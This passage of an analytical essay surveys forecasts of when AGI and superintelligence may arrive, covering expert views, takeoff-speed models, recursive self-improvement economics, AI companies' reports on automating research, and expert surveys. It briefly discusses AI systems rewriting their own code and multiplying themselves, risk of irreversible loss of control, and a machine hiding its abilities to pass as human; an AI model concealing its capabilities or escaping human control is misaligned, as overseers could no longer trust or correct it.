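This is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that most of what people know about the world doesn't come from text, and that AI needs to learn from something more like video, by predicting what will happen next. His figures don't measure how useful the data is. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, such as the same room from a slightly different angle, while text summarizes what people found worth recording.

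Progress in maths and coding is consistent with LeCun's view, since both use symbols and neither requires a feel for the physical world. But even if he is right about language models, superintelligence could still come early, because AI researchers do most of their work in text and code. A language model that became good enough at that work might invent the different kind of system that LeCun thinks is necessary. Researchers who expect superintelligence within years can therefore accept that such a model would be bad at physical tasks.

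That reply fails if good research requires the understanding that LeCun says these models lack. METR's November results support him a little, because the models did badly at deciding what was worth testing, though they may have had less training in it.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He pointed out that models don't keep learning on the job as a new employee does. He had also led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, where he saw how long it takes to turn a good demonstration into a reliable product. Going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as getting to 90% did, and going to 99.9% takes as much again.

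Karpathy's point applies to METR's chart, whose best-known figures are for 50% reliability. A system can have a very long horizon at that level and still be far from 99%. A 50% success rate would be unacceptable in an accountant but exceptional in a researcher testing new ideas. AI research may tolerate failure unusually well, because researchers can run many experiments and keep the ones that work. Karpathy could then be right about most jobs but wrong about AI research, the job that matters most to those who expect superintelligence within years.

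One year of progress is too little to confirm or refute a ten-year estimate. It has made agents more useful for long tasks, but OpenAI's and Google's models reach an 80% success rate only on short ones, which is the sort of problem he described.

### Ord's 2038

Toby Ord's median is 2038, but he thinks the median is the least useful part of his forecast. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, he gives an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, or about 2029 to 2126. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five.

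Ord argues mainly from the fact that well-informed people, from different fields and with different evidence, have disagreed about the date for years. Someone who is sure of a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are mistaken. If they are all equally good at judging the question, that person would be right only by luck.

Ord also finds that the two camps overlap more than their headline estimates suggest. When Ord wrote the essay, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, and his likeliest year was 2028. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by 2028, and a 10% chance that it would not arrive by 2050. In the other camp, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord observes that "long" estimates used to mean thirty years or more with no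 sign of AGI, and now often mean ten or twenty.

Ord's argument is weaker when experts share evidence and then change their minds. The AI Futures Project changed its dates after Ord published, because of a report he hadn't seen. If METR's estimate is right, some of the disagreement he relied on arose because people didn't know how fast Anthropic was progressing. But a forecaster who moves from 2030 to 2027 in one autumn might change the date by as much again after the next report.

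Ord's date of 2038 is for transformative AI, by which he means systems that are powerful enough to take over the world and have at least doubled the pace of science and technology. Someone who accepts that date could still expect superintelligence, by Bostrom's definition, a few years earlier. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord compares a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. It might need from six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to gain the experience that senior work requires.

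The balanced portfolio Ord recommends is meant to cover his whole range of dates. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should prepare for both an eruption and a quiet year, and she can't wait until the experts agree. Giving up on slow projects would also be a mistake. Ord once thought AI was too close for him to write another book. He now thinks he was probably wrong, because a book needs about five years to have much effect and he sees a four in five chance that transformative AI won't arrive in that time.

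A later arrival also changes which plans are worth pursuing. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the same companies and the same American president will probably be in charge. By 2035 the leading companies might be different, China might make its own advanced chips, and voters might care much more about AI. Ord would put less effort into plans that depend on whoever is powerful today. Mowshowitz, whose dates are much earlier, gives similar advice. He considers a plan bad if it would take too long to work should transformative AI arrive in 2027, or if it has no fallback should AI arrive later.

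### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

Some people think AGI already exists. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the Spanish newspaper Expansión ran an article headlined "AGI has arrived". Much of the excitement came from Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. OpenAI announced that Astra had "saturated" the test, meaning its score had almost no room left to improve.

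ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with software that handles every company's model the same way, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized deep learning, disputed that Astra is AGI.

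The higher score is fair, because people use notes and calculators too, and an employer would care about what the whole system can do. But even a perfect score would show only that Astra can solve this kind of puzzle, while AGI has to match people across most intellectual tasks.

Astra's results elsewhere are uneven. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that it scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's maths index but 164 on the software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. In November, Epoch tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and five other models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

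The date of AGI therefore depends on the standard used. An article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that the best systems of the time already qualified. By that standard, Legg's estimate of 2028 and Goertzel's of 2029 were too late. Both may be too early if AGI must be able to do an Epoch employee's job, which current systems cannot do.

Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see from the valley that they will have to walk through it, and can sensibly rope themselves together first. Once the mist begins, they may disagree about whether they are in the cloud yet. Ord thinks it is already "a bit misty". He compares superintelligence to standing above the cloud, where everyone can agree that they have come through it.

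## How long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take

Researchers who agree on when human-level AI will arrive can still differ by decades on when superintelligence will follow. Goertzel now expects a gap of months, while the experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey expected superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI. If human-level AI arrived in 2029, as Goertzel expects, a one-year gap would put superintelligence in 2030, and a thirty-year gap would put it in 2059.

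When superintelligence would arrive also depends on when the gap began. Someone who thinks that AGI had already arrived by February 2026 would expect a gap of "months" to end soon, while someone with a stricter standard for AGI would say that the gap hasn't begun.

### An AI that rewrites its own code

Goertzel has shortened his estimate of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. In 2020, Mind Matters reported that he expected it to be under three years. In his 2026 debate with Shapira, he estimated months.

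The case for such a short gap relies on an AI that can rewrite its own code. People can't edit their neurons, but an AGI that consists of a program can read that program, and Goertzel wants AGI systems to be able to reason about their own code. If such a system programs as well as the people who built it, it can take over their work and run as many copies of itself as the available computers can hold, which would start recursive self-improvement.

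Goertzel also told his 2020 interviewer that sceptics want to think human cognition is "more special and elusive than it actually is". He was talking about reaching the human level, but if nothing is special about that level, there is no particular reason for AI progress to stop there.

Rewriting code would help some kinds of AI more than others. OpenCog has an explicit logical part that a programmer, or another program, can inspect and change. A large language model's abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers set by training, and nobody knows how to make a model much smarter by editing those numbers directly. The model can improve the training program instead, but then someone has to run the training, which takes many chips and often months. Goertzel's estimate is therefore easier to believe if AGI comes from a design like his than from the systems that currently lead the field. Even then,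 hardware might slow the step to superintelligence. In 2020 Goertzel thought existing computers were badly suited to AGI, and chips take much longer to change than code.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. According to the chapter summary *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Both of Goertzel's estimates are moderate by this standard, although most people would call them fast. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

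Other writers use the words differently, and "gradual" often means a few years. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as having long expected a relatively gradual takeoff, but in September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

To explain what determines the speed, Bostrom used a formula:

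rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to make the system smarter by a given amount. While people do the research, optimization power grows only as fast as companies can hire and spend. Once the AI does most of the research, optimization power grows with the AI's own intelligence.

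Suppose the AI does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power equals its intelligence, I. Let I be 1 at the human level, let recalcitrance also start at 1, and measure time in years.

- If recalcitrance stays at 1, the rate of change is I, and intelligence grows exponentially, as eᵗ.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the rate is I ÷ I, or 1. The AI gets smarter, but each step gets harder at the same pace, so growth is linear: 1 + t.
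- If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the rate is I × I. Intelligence then follows 1 ÷ (1 − t), which goes to infinity after one year.

| Recalcitrance | Time to 10 times human level | Time to 100 times | Time to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | 0.9 years | 0.99 years | 0.999 years |
| Stays constant | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |
| Rises in proportion | 9 years | 99 years | 999 years |

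If human-level AI arrived in the middle of 2029, it would reach 100 times the human level in 2030, 2034 or 2128, depending on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises. The 99-year wait until 2128 would shrink to 18 years if recalcitrance rose only with the square root of intelligence.

The starting growth rate matters as much as the shape of the curve. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy points out that a savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. The constant case in the table takes 4.6 years because it assumes a growth rate of 100% a year. At 1%, it would take about 460 years.

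Bostrom didn't think that intelligence could become infinite, although one of his curves goes to infinity at 18 months. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a critical review of *Superintelligence*, quotes him as saying that the curve's assumptions would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". He offered the equations for illustration only.

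Bostrom's formula doesn't predict a date, because nobody knows how recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, will change. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called the same unknown the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He considered it the key issue. The formula still narrows the disagreement. Someone who expects a gap of months must think that recalcitrance starts very low or falls, and someone who expects a century must think that it starts high or rises steeply.

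Intelligence also has no agreed unit. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress is roughly linear on the usual rating scale but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether growth is exponential or linear therefore depends partly on the scale. Growth to infinity in finite time depends less on the scale, because when a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

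### The time each round takes

Ernest Davis, the computer scientist whose review MIRI was answering, objected that running faster only saves time. But saving time is what would shorten the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. MIRI also concedes in its reply that if a breakthrough needs a huge particle accelerator, somebody has to build it first, and the speed of thought may then matter much less.

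AI research requires experiments and training runs. Bostrom's formula treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a new system has to be built before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time from one system to the next the generation time.

The most explosive case in the table is much slower if the AI improves in rounds rather than continuously. With one round a year, its intelligence goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, so it passes 100 at the end of the fourth year instead of just before the end of the first. With a round every six months, it passes 100 after two and a half years. Its intelligence also never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount.

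Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shrink quickly enough. Halving the length of each round is enough, as in Yudkowsky's calculation for 2021. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length is infinite. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the rounds can get arbitrarily short. An AI might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. The quick rounds change only a small part of the system, so their gains would probably run out soon.

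He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over the research, settle at a steady but much faster exponential rate, and finally level off. The time from human-level AI to superintelligence then depends as much on how long each round of improvement takes as on how much it achieves. Suppose each round doubles the system's ability and superintelligence takes seven doublings. The gap is seven months if a round takes one month, three and a half years if it takes six months, and fourteen years if it takes two years. Goertzel and someone who expects a slow takeoff could agree about how much each round achieves and differ only about how long it takes.

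The gap could still be short even if each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of ordinary progress. A gap that would last thirty years at the human pace would then last three.

### Scarce chips and easy gains

A company with a million AI researchers would still have to share its chips among them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If testing new ideas takes that much computing power, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips, though the shortage matters less if they can design cleverer, smaller experiments. Economists' attempts to measure how well researchers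 can replace computing power have so far been inconclusive.

Some better methods may also need more chips before they help at all. In an extreme model by Cunningham and colleagues, an AI's capability is its computing power multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, but quality above the level of the computing power has no effect. With 10 units of computing power, raising the quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until somebody builds more data centres.

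The usual reply is that better AI pays for more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which higher output finances further research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and six years is much longer than a few months. New data centres also need permission, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

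Another objection is that the easy gains run out. Industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep productivity growing at the same rate. AI also faces hard limits. A program that already gets half of the theoretical speed out of a chip can't get more than twice as fast. And if training has two equally expensive steps and AI makes only one of them free, training still costs half of what it did.

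Other parts of AI have had far more room for improvement. By one measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly exhausts one kind of improvement and then progresses more slowly until it can help with another. A forecaster who measured the speed of progress during a spurt would underestimate the time between human-level AI and superintelligence.

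Progress might also be fast only in some abilities. Self-improvement requires an AI that is good at AI research, where a computer can check many of the results, but superintelligence requires much broader abilities. AI could improve rapidly at coding and mathematics first, then take much longer to develop good judgement in politics or business. The improved AI could also shorten that wait if it discovered a way for AI to learn new skills from far fewer examples.

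### What the AI companies report

By late 2026 AI was already affecting AI research, but most of the figures came from AI companies. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the figure.

Having AI do a larger share of the work doesn't necessarily make the work much faster. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. METR's October estimate of a doubled pace doesn't contradict this, because METR did not attribute all of the speed-up to AI.

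Part of the explanation is that human code review now holds Anthropic back, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing code takes 80% of a team's time and reviewing takes 20%, making the writing ten times as fast makes the whole job about 3.6 times as fast, and even instant writing would make it only five times as fast. The limit disappears if AI can do the reviewing too, but then the company has to trust code that no person has checked.

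Anthropic has reported some progress in research judgement as well. In its comparison of Claude with human researchers on deciding what to do next, Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. These figures are also self-reported, and they are slightly at odds with METR's finding in November that models were much weaker at judgement than at coding.

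OpenAI's figures mostly measure AI use. A chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably find the agents useful, since they spend so much on them, but spending doesn't measure what the research achieved.

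In a September post, Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was, and read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures for agents on tasks of several hours improved between March and October, so his reading doesn't fit all of the evidence. Other researchers expected the change to come soon. In the same month Hinton, his fellow deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark and others published a paper that, according to Exame, tentatively extrapolated that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

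Anthropic has described three possible futures, according to The Decoder. Progress might stall, AI might make companies far more productive while people still choose the direction, or AI might take over its own improvement completely. Anthropic sees itself on the second path and thinks a stall is unlikely because its curves have not flattened yet. This is fairly weak evidence, since growth that will later level off can look exponential for a long time.

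### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how strong the feedback has to be. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up by itself, with no increase in human researchers or computing power. In Bostrom's terms, this is roughly the line between constant and falling recalcitrance. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

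They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort spent improving it had both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On this index, the last quantity is about 6.5. The middle quantity must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

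To estimate the real figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies at the start of that period had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering work. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required about a ninefold increase.

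The true figure may well be below 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and engineers' work is only one part of research. But AI became much more useful towards the end of the period the average covers, so the latest gain could be higher than the average. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the measurement. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms have been improving tenfold each year instead of threefold. If only that number changes, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. The calculation therefore gives little support for certainty about whether an explosion has begun.

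METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It also criticizes the use of "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. Some people mean any help AI gives to AI research, which has certainly begun, while others mean AI research done without people, which has not.

Crossing the threshold would not determine how long the gap lasts either. In the Forethought paper, Ord argues that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, since the feedback may weaken or strengthen later. He also proposes tracking how long each round of improvement takes, and suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report these times.

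The companies could measure the feedback much better than outsiders can. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic could give some research teams the new model, leave the others with the old one, and see whether the first group gets about 15% more done.

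## What surveys and forecasting panels have found

Most of the estimates so far come from one person or a small team. Surveys collect dates from many researchers, and Goertzel and Bostrom each helped to run one. Nearly all the surveys are about human-level AI, so anyone who wants a date for superintelligence usually has to add a guess about how long it would take to follow.

### The 2009 AGI conference

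In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel describe their survey of 21 people at a conference on AGI in Washington, DC, in March 2009. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students, and the others included research leaders at small AI organizations, two corporate researchers and a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research.

The AGI-09 survey asked when AI would reach four milestones: solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, passing the Turing test, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing the human level. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for the third-grade milestone, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. For the Turing test, AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* also gives median dates of 2020 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

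The participants' answers varied a good deal around those medians. Seven of the 21 expected Nobel-quality AI within 20 years, and five of those seven also expected superhuman AI by then, according to *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a post by destinyland on the technology site Slashdot. Others answered "never", and Elhefnawy (2010) found in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* that this answer was most common for superhuman AI.

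The participants also disagreed about the order of the milestones, though they agreed that superhuman AI wouldn't come before the rest. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that can do such science would have to hide its abilities in order to pass for a person.

The survey also asked what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year, though because of a typo some participants read $1 billion. Participants' estimated dates changed by only a few years. Several thought so much money would slow the work down because researchers would spend their time on fundraising and administration. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people.

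This is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's claim in 2010 that a serious, funded effort could bring a singularity within ten years. The participants worked on the same problem and would have received some of the money, so they had no obvious reason to play down its effect. Several did agree with him that the money should go in modest sums to a variety of groups rather than to one crash programme.

The choice of conference probably made the dates earlier, because people who think AGI is hopeless seldom attend a conference about building it. At AI@50, a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people answered a question about when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is harder than passing the Turing test, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

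A later poll shows the same pattern. Goertzel's SingularityNET and the company GoodAI polled attendees at the 2018 Prague conference on human-level AI. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that 37% expected human-level AI within ten years and only 2% thought it would never come.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reach people with more varied views. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to four groups:

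- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, who were mostly theorists and often critical of big claims about AI
- participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford, most of whom did technical work
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI

The questionnaire defined HLMI as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The table shows the median answers.

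| Group | Invited | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 comes largely from attendees of the AGI conferences, who gave 72 of the 170 answers. The other three groups all had medians between 2048 and 2050. Counting each group equally would give about 2047.

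In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the mean of the 50% dates was 2081, four decades later than the median. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers raise a mean much more than a median. Both averages exclude anyone who ticked "never". For the 90% date, that was 28 people, or about one in six, so the median of 2075 probably makes the group look more certain than it was.

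The questionnaire then asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists and to estimate how likely machine intelligence was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. That level of ability is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, though "most professions" is slightly less demanding than "virtually all domains".

| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
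|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 75% |

The groups disagreed much more about the step from HLMI to superintelligence than about when HLMI would arrive. Their median dates for a 90% chance of HLMI were only five years apart, 2065 for the AGI group and 2070 for the most-cited authors. But the median chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years was 90% in the AGI group and 50% among the most-cited authors. If the length of the gap doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives, the AGI group's medians imply at least an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of superintelligence by 2095, and the most-cited authors' medians imply at least a 45% chance (0.9 × 0.5) by 2100.

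### The people who didn't answer

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, had given a keynote speech at the 2011 conference but refused to fill in the questionnaire, so the table doesn't include his view. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and wrote that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided".

Refusals of this kind distort a survey's results only when they form a consistent pattern. In a group of 100 researchers, half might expect HLMI by 2050. If 42% of that half answer a survey and only 20% of the other half do, the survey receives 31 answers, a response rate of 31%, the same as Müller and Bostrom's. Of those 31 people, 21 expect HLMI by 2050, so the survey reports 68% when the true figure is 50%.

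The invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which may have encouraged this pattern. Many conference attendees also knew the two organizers, which helps explain why attendees answered more often than the Greek researchers.

Müller and Bostrom checked for this by picking 28 non-respondents at random and pressing them to answer, and three did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their colleagues, and the third gave dates later than their group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that the majority who hadn't responded expected later dates, though they admitted that the sample was very small. The check would also miss the people most like Dreyfus, since they would be among the 25 who still didn't answer.

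### Every task or every occupation

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues avoided some of these problems in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. They offered payment and didn't mention the survey's topic in the invitation. 352 people (21%) responded.

The respondents had fewer citations and less experience than a sample of people who didn't respond. This difference probably had little effect on the results, because neither citations nor experience predicted when someone expected HLMI. Where people had studied mattered far more. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with degrees from North America.

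Grace and colleagues defined HLMI more strictly, as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061.

Some respondents were asked about occupations instead. Full automation of labour was defined as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 122 years, or by 2138.

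These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. Both questions are about what machines could do, so slow adoption by employers shouldn't affect either answer.

The answers about particular jobs have the same problem. The Asian group's median date for automating the job of AI researcher was 109 years away, but its forecast for machines that do every task was 30 years. The second forecast implies that machines will do AI research better than people by the 2040s. Someone who expected that job to be automated only in the 2120s would not expect AI to start improving itself soon.

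AI Impacts repeated the survey several times with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the second-latest round, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio covers the latest in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the latest round's answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

| Survey taken | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date: every task | 50% date: every occupation |
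|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, and a table by AI Impacts gives 2060. The 1,580 people in the last row are those left after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake from 2,052 responses.)

Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the 2024 forecast by 56 years, three times as much as the task forecast moved in the eight years between the first survey and the last. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the difference is so large, though the definitions and how they asked the questions may explain part of it.

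Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether the respondents expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for generations. He suspects that they didn't think hard about it and assumed that life would continue at its normal pace. I find this plausible. A researcher can answer the question about tasks by extrapolating from recent progress, but "all occupations" brings to mind priests, judges and nannies, and respondents can easily slip from considering whether a machine could do the job to considering whether anyone would want it to.

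AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 answers by pooling the two questions. It gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. It recommends quoting two such points instead of a single median year. The 55-year range represents the answers better than "2047", which uses only one of two questions that should have had the same answer.

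### Smaller effects of wording and method

The form of the question affects forecasts even when the event is the same. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and others for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years. Anyone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers. But in the paper's regression, people asked for a year expected a wait about 30% shorter than people asked for a probability. Nobody knows which form produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

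How researchers combine answers also changes the result. For HLMI, Grace and colleagues turned each person's three answers into a curve showing the probability of arrival by each year, then averaged the curves. For full automation of labour, the averaged curve took 122 years to reach 50%, while the median respondent gave a 50% chance within 100 years.

### How far the dates have moved

In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, but the 2023 survey also recruited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the change may come from asking different people.

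Two groups of machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave dates for HLMI that were 17 years apart. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the report on that survey, found that new respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2059. People who had also taken part in 2016 gave a combined date of 2076, up from 2062 three years earlier. Given the gap between the two groups, the change from 2047 to 2042 is too small to mean much alone, but the fall of nearly twenty years since 2016 is harder to attribute to chance.

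The latest date would probably be earlier if more people from the leading AI companies had answered. Portfolio reports that the survey likely has too few of them, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The survey answers are also nearly two years old, and many respondents may have changed their minds since.

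Müller and Bostrom's overall date of 2040 is close to AI Impacts' latest date of 2042, but the earlier survey used a much less demanding definition of HLMI. The researchers surveyed in 2012 would presumably have given a later date if they had answered the harder question, so opinion has probably changed more in twelve years than the two dates suggest.

### A standing panel and a forecasting site

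*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a different design, in which the same 339 experts from industry, universities and policy answer questions every month. This makes it easier to tell whether people have changed their minds. The panel also includes superforecasters, generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting contests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026. A system counted as AGI only if it was commercially available, outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

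The panel forecast whether more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, not directly when one would exist. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of it happening before 2100, and their date for a 50% chance was slightly earlier, 2047.

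Without the condition, the panel's figures imply only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

The panel's medians also hide wide disagreement among its experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the panel's 2025 answers on whether AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

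Metaculus, a website where anyone can post and revise forecasts, gives much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. In September 2025, *Timelines to AGI*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, gave the Metaculus median for weak AGI as 2027. Unless that page was out of date, the forecast moved later during months when many others were moving earlier.

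The Metaculus forecasters are not a random sample either. People who forecast AGI in their free time may expect it sooner than people who don't. The two groups also answered questions with different criteria, so the 18 years between October 2032 and the panel's 2050 don't measure how far they disagree.

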